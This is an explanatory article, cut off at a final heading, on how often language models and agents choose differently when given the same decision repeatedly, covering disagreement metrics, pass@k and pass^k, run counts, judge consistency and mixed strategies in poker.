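# How often language models contradict themselves on the same decision, and what this means for evaluating agents

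## What does it mean for a model to contradict itself on the same decision?

A language model is a program that reads a text and produces a continuation of it. When the text describes a situation and asks for a choice, the continuation contains a decision. Self-disagreement occurs when the same model reads the same text again and makes a different decision. It matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, send messages or place orders. An agent's decisions have effects, and most published scores for agents are based on a single attempt at each task.

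*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Texas Hold'em poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, held the queen and jack of hearts before any shared cards were dealt. The pot held 15 chips, and the model had 1,000 chips and had to put in 10 to stay in the hand. It could fold (give up the hand), call (match the 10) or raise (bet more), and it raised to 25.

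Suppose someone sends the model the same description ten times, each time in a new conversation, and gets, say, seven raises, two calls and a fold. Each conversation starts with no record of the others, so the model has no earlier commitment to break. The outputs contradict each other, but only someone who compares them can see it.

A decision spot is one fully specified situation in which a model must choose an action, such as a refund request with the shop's policy attached. The term "spot" is also used by poker players. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues), a test set of 11,000 poker situations, defines a spot as the combination of a player's private cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. A run is one independent attempt at a spot or a task, started from a fresh context.

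### A distribution over actions

A language model does not store one answer per question. It builds text out of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text y gives the probability of that text for the input x, which Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write as π(y | x). Different texts can end in the same action: one run may reason about the price of a call and raise, another about the player's seat at the table and also raise. The probability of an action a is therefore a sum:

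P(a | x) = Σ π(y | x), taken over all texts y that end in action a.

Together, these probabilities form the model's action distribution for the spot. There are too many possible texts to compute the sum directly, so researchers estimate the probabilities by running the spot many times and counting how often the model chooses each action. In the poker illustration, the estimates are 0.7 for raise, 0.2 for call and 0.1 for fold, so raise is the most frequent action.

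A run draws one action from this distribution. Temperature is a setting that changes the token probabilities before each draw, with lower values concentrating them more on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that agents' scores still varied from run to run at this setting, even though the runs should have been identical.

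A single answer reveals little about how much probability a model gave to other answers. A model can look settled on one action and still give real weight to another. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with number sequences that have more than one correct continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. The paper examined the probabilities that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 assigned to possible continuations. The model's top choice was fairly stable, but it usually ranked the correct alternatives above every wrong answer.

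### Four meanings of "consistency"

Researchers use "consistency" and "self-consistency" for at least four different things, and a result about one often does not apply to the others.

A model contradicts itself when it makes different decisions about the same action on identical input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "consistency" for whether a system behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions.

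They treat an agent's response to rewording as a separate property, robustness. Their example is a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" in one message and "end my plan" in another; a robust agent treats the two alike. Other work combines the two properties. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts on which a model should succeed every time, including on slight variations of the tasks. A low score could come from unstable answers to the same prompt, sensitivity to wording, or both.

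Other research compares what a model states with what it does. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then had them bet on those events at market odds. No model bet on the side of its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any setting. Yet the direction of each model's bets was stable when the researchers changed the rule for valuing winnings, with new bets correlating with old ones at around 85–90%. The two prompts differed, so this is not a test on identical input, but it shows that a model's actions can agree with one another while conflicting with its stated beliefs.

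Poker researchers have looked for the same kind of gap. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing inconsistency" for a hand in which the model's written reasoning points to a fold but it calls or raises. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divided the gap into two steps, from reasoning to announced decision and from announced decision to action. Agents almost always carried out the decision they had announced; for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the two differed in only 0.7% of decisions. The inconsistency arose in the first step. In one logged hand, the agent estimated its share of the pot at 42%, noted that a call needed only 16.7% to break even, restated a rule that required a raise with those numbers, and then called. These mismatches occur within a single run. A model could also contradict itself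 across runs by reasoning its way to a raise in one and a fold in the next, even if it acted on its reasoning both times.

The fourth use is the most confusing, because it names a technique. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced "self-consistency" as a decoding method that samples many lines of reasoning for one question and keeps the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single answer built from the likeliest token at each step. The gain depends on disagreement among the samples, because if all 40 ended in the same answer, the vote would return that answer. A large benefit from "self-consistency" is therefore a sign that the model's answers vary, and *Self-Consistency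 & Contradiction*, an online survey of this literature, also warns against reading the benefit as proof of a coherent model.

### Why identical input is the cleanest case

A model may answer a reworded question differently because the rewording changed the meaning. "End my plan" might refer to a phone contract and "cancel my subscription" to a magazine, so an agent may be right to handle them differently.

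When researchers compare what a model says with what it does, the result depends on how they extract the statement. Yufeng Wang measured the gap between announced and executed decisions twice for Claude Haiku 4.5. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch of 26.4%. When the prompt made the agent write its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch fell to the 0.7% given above, so most of the apparent contradiction came from the program misreading the text.

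With identical input, nothing in the question has changed. Whatever produced the second answer must lie in the system that answered: the random draw, or the software and hardware that run the model. The comparison also works without an answer key. If two runs choose different actions and only one action can be right, at least one of the runs is wrong, and an observer who knows nothing about poker can establish that much. (Some spots do have several good actions, and optimal poker itself sometimes requires a player to mix them at random.)

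Two runs face an identical decision only if they have the same instructions, conversation so far, tool descriptions, settings and model version. In a task with many steps, only the first decision is certain to meet this condition, because the runs face different situations once their actions differ. Technical faults can also look like changes in behaviour, so *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares runs only after excluding those in which the test environment failed or the account ran out of credit.

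### Agentic evaluations and the single-run score

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and grades the output. In an agentic evaluation, the system receives a task, a set of tools and an environment to work in, and acts over many turns before a grader checks the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the result is graded on whether the reservation exists in the database. The full record of a run, including every message, tool call and response, is called its trajectory. The harness is the software that lets the model read files, call tools and act, so any score measures the model and the harness together.

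SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, consists of 500 problem reports from software projects on GitHub. For each report, the agent has to change the code so that a set of automated tests passes. A single-run score is the share of problems the agent solves when it attempts each one once.

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents report results from a single run per task. This practice came from earlier work on code generation, where researchers introduced pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Most evaluators estimate that probability from only one attempt per task.

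Cost is a large part of the reason for reporting single-run scores. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, does so for most of its results, citing the expense of running the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories and used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million tokens per pass through the benchmark.

The average can also look steady while results on individual tasks change, because the changes cancel out. The SWE-agent developers ran their main configuration, built on GPT-4, six times on a smaller version of the benchmark, and it scored between 17.33% and 18.67% each time. Across the six runs, the agent solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once. It cannot have solved more than 17.33% every time, since that was its score in the weakest run. It therefore solved at least 15% of the tasks in some runs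 but not others, nearly as many as it solved in a typical run.

Some evaluators now repeat their runs. Anthropic recommends several attempts per task, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* uses five, arguing that a pass in only one of the five is "luck recorded as competence".

### Consistent is not the same as correct

Two models can each score 70% on a single run of 100 spots but differ in consistency. One gets the same 70 right on every run, while the other has a 70% chance of getting any given spot right. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

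Consistency and correctness are separate, and a model can show any combination of the two in a given spot. The counts in the table are again illustrative and cover ten runs of a spot where raising is the right action. The vote percentages assume that the most common action in five fresh runs wins.

| | Most frequent action is right | Most frequent action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | *Consistent and right.* Ten raises. One run always passes, and a vote changes nothing. | *Consistent and wrong.* Ten calls. One run always fails, and a vote changes nothing. |
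| Different actions | *Inconsistent but usually right.* Seven raises, three calls. One run passes 70% of the time, a vote 84%. | *Inconsistent and usually wrong.* Three raises, seven calls. One run passes 30% of the time, a vote 16%. |

Repeating a question cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Researchers call this a self-consistent error, and even strong models make them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. When frontier models of 2025 missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. For GPT-5, voting across runs corrected only 18 of 1,037 questions. Similarly, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the full-size model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than the smaller "mini" version.

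If a model is inconsistent but usually right, voting over more runs brings the chance of a right result closer to certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that voting can succeed even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers scatter over many values. This can happen on a mathematics problem, which has endless possible wrong numbers, but not on a decision with only three actions. If the right action has a probability of 0.3, the other two share 0.7, so at least one of them has 0.35 or more, and a wrong action wins the vote in the long run.

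The answers to the law school questions show both kinds of inconsistency. Small models gave five identical answers on only 35–45% of the questions. Majority voting raised their scores by a net 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. For one of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected the first answer on 98 questions but replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on 58. The single-run score had therefore counted 58 answers as correct that the model did not usually give.

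Pass-or-fail grades don't distinguish an agent that repeats one mistake from an agent that makes a new mistake on each run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by their repeated results into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved, and both kinds of failure fall into the last group. For example, in a poker spot where raising is right, a model that folds in half its runs and calls in the other half fails every time, although any two runs picked at random will disagree about half the time.

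## How is self-disagreement measured?

The simplest test of whether a model contradicts itself is to run one decision spot twice and compare the actions. If the model chooses action a with probability p_a, both runs choose it with probability p_a × p_a. Adding up these squares over all the available actions gives the chance that the two runs agree. The remainder is the self-disagreement of the spot:

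d = 1 − Σ p_a²

A model that always raises has d = 0. An even split between two actions gives 0.5, and an even split between folding, calling and raising gives 0.67, the maximum for three actions. The self-disagreement rate D is the average of d over all the spots in a test. d has to be calculated within each spot before averaging, because pooling the actions from a hundred different hands would mostly measure how varied the hands were.

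Models with the same D can behave quite differently. A model with D = 0.10 might split evenly between two actions on a fifth of the spots and never vary on the rest, or it might depart from its usual action about one time in twenty on every spot. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to report d for each spot as well as the average.

### Counting pairs of runs

Evaluators don't know the probabilities, so they work from counts. Suppose ten runs of a poker spot produce six raises, three calls and one fold. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Fifteen of those pairs consist of two raises and three consist of two calls, so 18 pairs agree and 27 disagree. The estimate of d is 27/45, or 0.60. In general, for n runs of which n_a chose action a:

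estimate of d = 1 − Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Counting only pairs of different runs makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any number of runs from two upwards. Putting the observed shares straight into the definition gives 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, which is too low because squaring the shares also compares each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. With n runs, the shortfall is 1/n of the unbiased estimate, which is a tenth with ten runs and a half with two. Figures for the same model will therefore tend to differ between studies that use this formula with different numbers of runs.

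*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) used the share of agreeing pairs to measure how reproducibly six models turned software requirements into logical formulas. Each requirement was run five times, which gives ten pairs of runs. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that this share is the item term in Fleiss' measure of agreement between raters, a statistic for people who sort the same items into categories, with the runs here taking the place of the raters.

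Fleiss' full measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how common each category is overall. If a model folds almost every hand, chance agreement is very high, so the corrected figure can be low even though the model rarely contradicts itself. The uncorrected pair count is therefore the right one for D.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) applies the same estimate to matching pennies, a game in which each player gains from being unpredictable. For each prompt, it calculates the percentage of pairs of replies that choose the same action, then reports the average across prompts. D is 100 minus that average.

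### Other ways to summarise the same runs

Many studies report the share of the most frequent action, which is 0.6 in the poker example. Others report entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the next action is. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and the poker example has about 1.3. The table compares these measures for three sets of ten runs.

| Counts over ten runs | Estimate of d | Share of most frequent action | Entropy (bits) |
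|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 1.77 |

The share of the most frequent action is the same in every row because it ignores how the other four runs divide. It also overstates the model's consistency when there are few runs. Samanta and colleagues estimate it as the share of whichever answer came up most in the sample, and this estimate converges on the true value only as the number of samples grows. If a model splits evenly between two actions on a decision, the most frequent action in five runs has an average share of 0.69, although the true figure is 0.5.

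Entropy does count the other actions, and it gives a lot of weight to rare ones. But an entropy of 1.3 bits doesn't show how often two users would get different decisions, and small samples lower the estimate because actions that haven't appeared yet add nothing to it. The pair-based d is easy to interpret and can be estimated without bias. However, it treats all differences alike, so a raise against a call counts the same as a raise against a fold. It also doesn't show which action is right.

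Some researchers count "flips", which are decisions that change between trials. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which tests systems that recommend actions for students, submits each case ten times and reports the proportion of repeats that differ from the first trial. In the poker example, this rate depends heavily on which run came first. It is 44% (four of the nine later runs) if the first run was a raise, and 100% if it was the fold. Averaged over all possible orders, the flip rate is the same 0.60, but it is noisier because it uses only nine of the 45 pairs. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also counts changed decisions rather than changed wording, for the good reason that a model may write similar text while reversing its conclusion.

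A stricter summary counts the decision points on which every run agrees. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents ask before taking consequential actions, calls a model stable on a scenario if it makes the same decision in all five trials. This kind of figure falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model stays the same. If a model chooses its usual action 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, the probability that all runs agree is 0.82 for two runs, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. A five-run figure from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with a three-run figure from another.

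### When only pass or fail is recorded

Many evaluations keep a grade for each run and discard the action. Let q be the probability that a run on a given spot passes. Two runs receive different grades if one passes and the other fails, which can happen in either order. The outcome disagreement rate S for the spot is therefore:

S = 2q(1 − q)

S is zero when the model always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.5 when q is one half. With c passes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of S is 2c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)). If raising is right in the poker example, six runs pass and 24 of the 45 pairs differ in grade, so the estimate is 0.53. This is lower than d because three of the disagreeing pairs contain a call and the fold, which are different actions but both wrong. S also works for a whole task, where runs may differ at many steps. Comparing full trajectories requires separate measures.

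Rabanser and colleagues score the outcome consistency of a task as (2q − 1)², which equals 1 − 2S. The score runs from 0, when the agent is equally likely to pass or fail, to 1, when the result is always the same. Their February 2026 preprint divided the sample variance of a task's results by q(1 − q), with q taken from the same runs. These differ only by a constant factor, so every task with mixed results got the same score, whether the agent passed three or four runs out of five. A later version acknowledges a mistake in the calculation. The corrected score still uses the observed pass rate directly as q, so with five runs it implies an S that is a fifth too low.

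Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, describe what happens over k attempts. *PythonSaga* (2024) traces pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, to work on code generation by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. It suits a setting where a programmer can test k candidate programs and keep any that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. Their agents handle requests from simulated customers under a company's rules, and a company can't let a customer try five times and keep the best result. For one task with success probability q:

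pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k, estimated by 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = q^k, estimated by C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k runs out of the n recorded. The estimates count how many of these groups contain at least one pass, or only passes. A benchmark score is the average over tasks.

Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. With six passes and four failures, four of those groups fail entirely and 20 pass entirely, so pass@3 is 0.97 and pass^3 is 0.17. The shortcut of putting the observed pass rate of 0.6 straight into the definitions gives 0.94 and 0.22 instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which popularised the group-counting estimate of pass@k, showed that the shortcut consistently underestimates it. For pass^k, the shortcut overestimates, which makes the agent look more dependable than it is. The correction matters for comparisons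 because the number of samples varies widely. *PythonSaga* notes that the StarCoder developers drew 200 per problem from open models and 20 from models accessed through a paid interface.

For k = 2, pass@2 minus pass^2 equals S. In the example, pass@2 is 39/45 and pass^2 is 15/45, so S is 24/45, as found above. Readers can therefore calculate the outcome disagreement rate for any evaluation that reports both figures for two runs.

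pass^k depends on both ability and consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate them by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. This ratio is 1 for an agent that solves the same 70 of 100 tasks on every run, and 0.49 for an agent with a 70% chance of solving each task. But the ratio still depends partly on ability. An agent with a 0.9 probability of success on every task and one with a 0.1 probability both have an S of 0.18, yet their ratios are 0.81 and 0.01.

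*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. In its example, two evaluations both have 73% accuracy, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. For pass-or-fail results, these values correspond to an S of about 0.13 and 0.28. But ICC depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent, so a low value may mean only that the tasks are about equally hard, as the paper acknowledges.

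### How many runs are enough?

Five identical answers are fairly weak evidence that a model will keep choosing the same action. If the model chooses a different action with probability x on each run, it gives five identical answers with probability (1 − x)^5, which stays above 5% until x reaches 0.45. At 95% confidence, five identical answers are therefore compatible with up to a 45% chance of a different action on the next run. Ten identical answers lower that limit to 26%, 29 lower it to just under 10%, and 59 to just under 5%.

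Estimating the average over many spots takes far fewer runs per spot, because errors on individual spots tend to cancel. The minimum is two, since a single run contains no pair. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* finds that, on a fixed budget, an accuracy score varies least when the evaluator tests more items with fewer trials each. Extra runs per spot help slightly more when measuring D, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of runs. Suppose an evaluator can do 1,000 runs, and the model splits evenly on a fifth of the spots and always makes the same choice on the others. The standard error of D, its typical sampling error, is 0.013 with two runs on each of 500 spots, 0.015 with five runs on 200, and 0.020 with ten runs on 100. Five runs per spot is a sensible default for a broad test, though claims about a particular spot need many more. It is almost as precise as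 two and gives much more information about where the disagreement lies.

Adding runs should not change the average much if the estimate is sound. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models that grade text, measured agreement over three runs and found no significant difference with five.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Using the same number of runs for every decision wastes runs on the easy ones. An evaluator could stop once one action is clearly ahead, but checking after every run raises the chance of mistaking a random streak for a real lead. Earlier stopping rules, such as Adaptive-Consistency (2023), aimed to save computation and did not control this error.

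*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop sampling a model's answers. The evaluator chooses a target answer and a tolerated error rate, such as 5%, in advance. After each run, the rule either calls for another run or certifies that the target is the model's single most frequent answer. The chance of ever certifying a wrong target stays below the tolerated rate, no matter how many times the evaluator checks the results.

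The method resembles a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction λ of it on the target against its closest rival. Each appearance of the target multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, each appearance of the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If the target is no more likely than the rival, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most one in 60. CITE averages the stake over several values of λ and requires the average to reach 60 when the tolerated error is 5%. In the poker example, six raises against three calls turn a stake of 1 into only 1.4 with λ = 0.5.

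An answer that has not yet appeared could also be the model's most probable one. CITE therefore computes a lower limit for the target's probability and an upper limit for the probability of any unseen answer, and it stops only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one. After 12 runs, the upper limit for an unseen answer is still about 35%. This caution suits open questions, where nobody can list the answers beforehand, but in a poker spot with three legal actions, an evaluator already knows every possible answer.

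The number of runs CITE needs depends mostly on how close the two most common answers are in frequency. Ota and colleagues tested it on clinical questions from emergency rooms with Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CITE certified at least 98% of the targets after about 12 runs on average. In a simulation with more evenly spread answers, it needed about 234. When the top two answers are almost tied, it may not finish within any practical number of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate, an earlier method with an error guarantee, is stricter because it in effect requires the target to be more common than all the other answers combined. In the same simulation, it almost never certified anything, even with 2,048 runs.

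Ota and colleagues stress that a certificate of this kind shows what the model tends to do, not whether it is correct. It also doesn't estimate d, and runs from sampling that stops early are a poor basis for that estimate. Suppose an evaluator stops after two runs if they agree and otherwise adds a third. On a spot that the model splits evenly between two actions, the pair count then averages 0.33 instead of 0.5, because agreement ends the sampling. An evaluator who wants both a certificate and an estimate of d should fix in advance the number of runs used for the estimate and exclude any extra runs from it.

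### Fixing the conditions

These formulas are useful only if the runs meet the conditions for identical input described earlier, including a fresh context and a fixed model version and settings. For an agent, the evaluator also has to restore any files and databases that a previous run changed.

Temperature can account for much of a model's measured self-disagreement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 models grade essays repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and again at 0. The higher setting was responsible for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the model, so a consistency figure is hard to interpret without its temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature to zero where they could, but left reasoning models at the provider's defaults because those models don't offer the setting. Differences between reasoning models and the others in their data may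 therefore partly reflect the settings.

For the same reason, evaluators should record a reasoning model's effort level, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. In one version of the game in *Do Language Models Mix?*, two replies from Qwen3.8 27B agreed 77% of the time when the model answered immediately and 99% of the time when it reasoned first, so D was 0.23 without reasoning and 0.01 with it.

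### Deciding what counts as the same action

Suppose that, of the six raises in the poker example, three were to 25 chips, two to 30 and one to 40. If all raises count as the same action, d is 0.60. If the amount must also match, only seven of the 45 pairs agree and d is 0.84. Both figures are correct, but the evaluator has to either choose the rule before seeing the results or report both figures.

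One solution is to limit the choices in the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) allows only seven bet sizes in a simplified form of poker and asks for the action and amount on a single line. This makes the answers easy to compare, but it also makes the decision slightly artificial.

Tool calls raise the same issue, since an agent can look up a customer by name or by account number and get the same record. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that hold conversations and use tools, runs the reference call and accepts a match if the agent obtained the same output from any of its calls. τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the intended one, so different ways of issuing the same refund count as the same result. Newcomb and Ochoa grouped equivalent logical formulas together before counting pairs. Comparing effects is usually the fairest method for agents, but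 it can hide differences that matter, such as whether a run checked the customer's identity.

Invalid answers need their own category. In one poker hand from *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a DeepSeek model answered "raises" where the software accepted only "raise", and a retry fixed it. The paper analyses the corrected action and keeps the failed attempt on record, which is reasonable for a study of poker style. When measuring consistency, however, discarding such attempts can hide a real problem. If a model gives eight valid raises and two unusable answers, dropping the two gives d = 0, while keeping them as a category gives 0.36. If the test environment crashes, the evaluator should repeat the run rather than count it as an invalid answer.

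### Checking the judge

When a language model judges the answers, S also reflects the judge's own inconsistency. If an agent gives the same correct answer every time and the judge wrongly fails 5% of answers at random, two runs receive different grades with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%.

A judge's self-disagreement can be measured by having it grade the same stored answers several times. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 answers per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. Individual judgments can be much less consistent than averages. In *Rating Roulette*, the most reliable judge on MTBench, a set of open-ended conversation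 tasks, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

The scoring scale also affects this check. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) counts a judge as consistent only if three gradings produce exactly the same score from 0 to 100. Scores of 71, 72 and 71 fail that test, though all three are above a pass mark of 50. For S, the relevant measure is how often the judge's pass-or-fail verdict changes.

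A judge model can grade consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that each model gave an essay nearly the same grade every time but erred in its own direction, so more repetitions only made the biased estimate more precise. There was only one essay set, out of four, where the best model came closer to the reference grades than two trained human raters came to each other. An evaluator can avoid this problem by not using a judge when a program can read the action directly, as it can with a poker move or a database entry.

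## When is it right to choose differently in the same situation?

The measures described so far count every change of action as a contradiction. In some games, however, a player who always makes the same choice in the same situation does worse than one who varies it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws rock will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who picks among the three options at random, with equal probability, leaves the opponent no pattern to exploit and breaks even on average against anyone.

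A mixed strategy picks among several actions at random with set probabilities. If both players use the one-third mix, neither can do better by changing strategy while the other doesn't, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy can't lose in the long run, provided the players alternate positions. Maugin and Cazenave (2025) point out that this guarantee fails with three or more players in *SpinGPT*, a paper on a language model trained for three-player poker tournaments.

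Poker players vary how they play the same hand because their cards are hidden. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a player who bets all their chips only when holding two aces, the best starting hand. Opponents learn to fold, so the aces win very little. The player earns more by also betting everything with some weaker hands and sometimes betting less with aces.

Players and researchers find the right frequencies with solvers, programs that compute an approximate equilibrium. Many solvers use counterfactual regret minimisation, a method introduced in 2007, in which the program repeatedly plays against itself. At each decision it tracks each action's regret, meaning how much more that action would have earned, and in later rounds it chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game, the average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The output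 is a table of action frequencies for each hand a player might hold.

Maugin and Cazenave describe an expert who raises with a certain hand 70% of the time and calls 30% of the time in exactly the same situation. If those frequencies are right, a perfect player has

d = 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42

Two runs of that player disagree 42% of the time. An answer key that lists only the most frequent action would score the perfect player at 70% and a player who always raises at 100%.

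A player can sometimes produce the right mix without randomising. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes the target in poker as a set of frequencies across the range of hands, rather than one best action for each hand. Suppose a player always raises with the queen and jack of hearts, diamonds or spades, and always calls with the queen and jack of clubs. Before any shared cards appear, these four hands are equally strong. The opponent can't see the suits and so faces something close to a 75/25 mix, even though the player's d is zero on every spot. A low d therefore doesn't prove that a poker strategy is predictable.

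### Why the actions in a mix are worth the same

The expected value of an action is its average result over all the cards and opposing moves that could follow. In an equilibrium, every action in a player's mix has the same expected value against the opponent's strategy. If raising earned more than calling, the expert could gain by raising more than 70% of the time, so the mix would not be part of an equilibrium.

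*Do Language Models Mix?*, for example, uses a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt published in 2001. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives the prizes in dollars, Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 40, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row 40q + 10(1 − q) on average and Bottom earns 10q + 20(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 1/4, at $17.50 each. The same calculation with Column's prizes shows that Row must play Top half the time. Each player's mix therefore depends on the other player's prizes, which most people find counterintuitive.

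Row earns $17.50 against a Column player who keeps to the equilibrium, whether Row plays Top every time, Bottom every time or any mixture of the two. But a Column player who notices that Row always plays Top will switch to playing Right every time, and Row's earnings will drop to $10.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. An expected-value mistake is choosing an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is choosing an action that the equilibrium does use, but too often or too rarely. It loses no money until an opponent exploits it. In rock-paper-scissors, only frequency mistakes are possible.

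Whether two actions are equally good also depends on the opponent. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play newly generated two-player betting games, similar to simple forms of poker. In one three-card game, both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9/13 of the time, so the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out in their reasoning. But in the tournament, players who bet almost always held the king, so folding the queen was better, and GPT-5.4 folded. GPT-6 Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that called every time, and lost six chips per bluff.

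### Scoring disagreement by what it costs

An evaluator who knows the expected value of each action can split self-disagreement into a harmless part and a costly part. The first step is to mark as good every action whose value is within a small tolerance of the best one. The tolerance is necessary because solvers only approximate an equilibrium, so actions that should tie will differ slightly in the output. If g is the total probability that the model gives to good actions, then:

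harmless disagreement = g² − Σ p_a², summed over the good actions only

costly disagreement = d − harmless disagreement

The term g² is the chance that both runs choose a good action, and the sum removes the cases where they choose the same one. Costly disagreement covers every other disagreeing pair, so at least one run in each pair chose a losing action.

Suppose that in the earlier example of six raises, three calls and one fold, raising and calling are equally good, while folding gives up two chips. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 18 combine a raise with a call, and nine combine the fold with a raise or a call. The estimated d of 0.60 therefore consists of 0.40 from harmless disagreements and 0.20 from disagreements in which one run gives up chips. For the expert who raises 70% of the time, all of the 0.42 is harmless.

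Both figures should appear next to the average loss, which is the sum of each action's probability times the value it gives up. The model in the example loses 0.2 chips per decision. A model that folds on every run has no disagreement of either kind but loses two chips each time. If opponents can adapt, the evaluator also needs to compare the model's frequencies with the solver's, because a model that always raises in the 70/30 spot has no loss or disagreement, but opponents can easily exploit it.

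The same split applies to ordinary ties, such as the earlier case of a customer record that an agent can find by name or by account number. Switching between the two does no harm, but it also brings no benefit because there is no opponent to outwit. Such tasks usually have no solver, so the evaluator has to decide whether options are tied by comparing their consequences, including cost, delay and side effects. For example, a search by name is worse if it also displays other customers' details.

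Models often break ties in a consistent but arbitrary way. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, one version of the game is symmetric, so the prizes give no reason to prefer either action. Playing Row and reasoning before each answer, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Three commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. Half of the prompts listed the actions in the opposite order, so the pooled results looked like an even mix, although the models almost never varied their answers to any one prompt.

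### How poker benchmarks handle mixing

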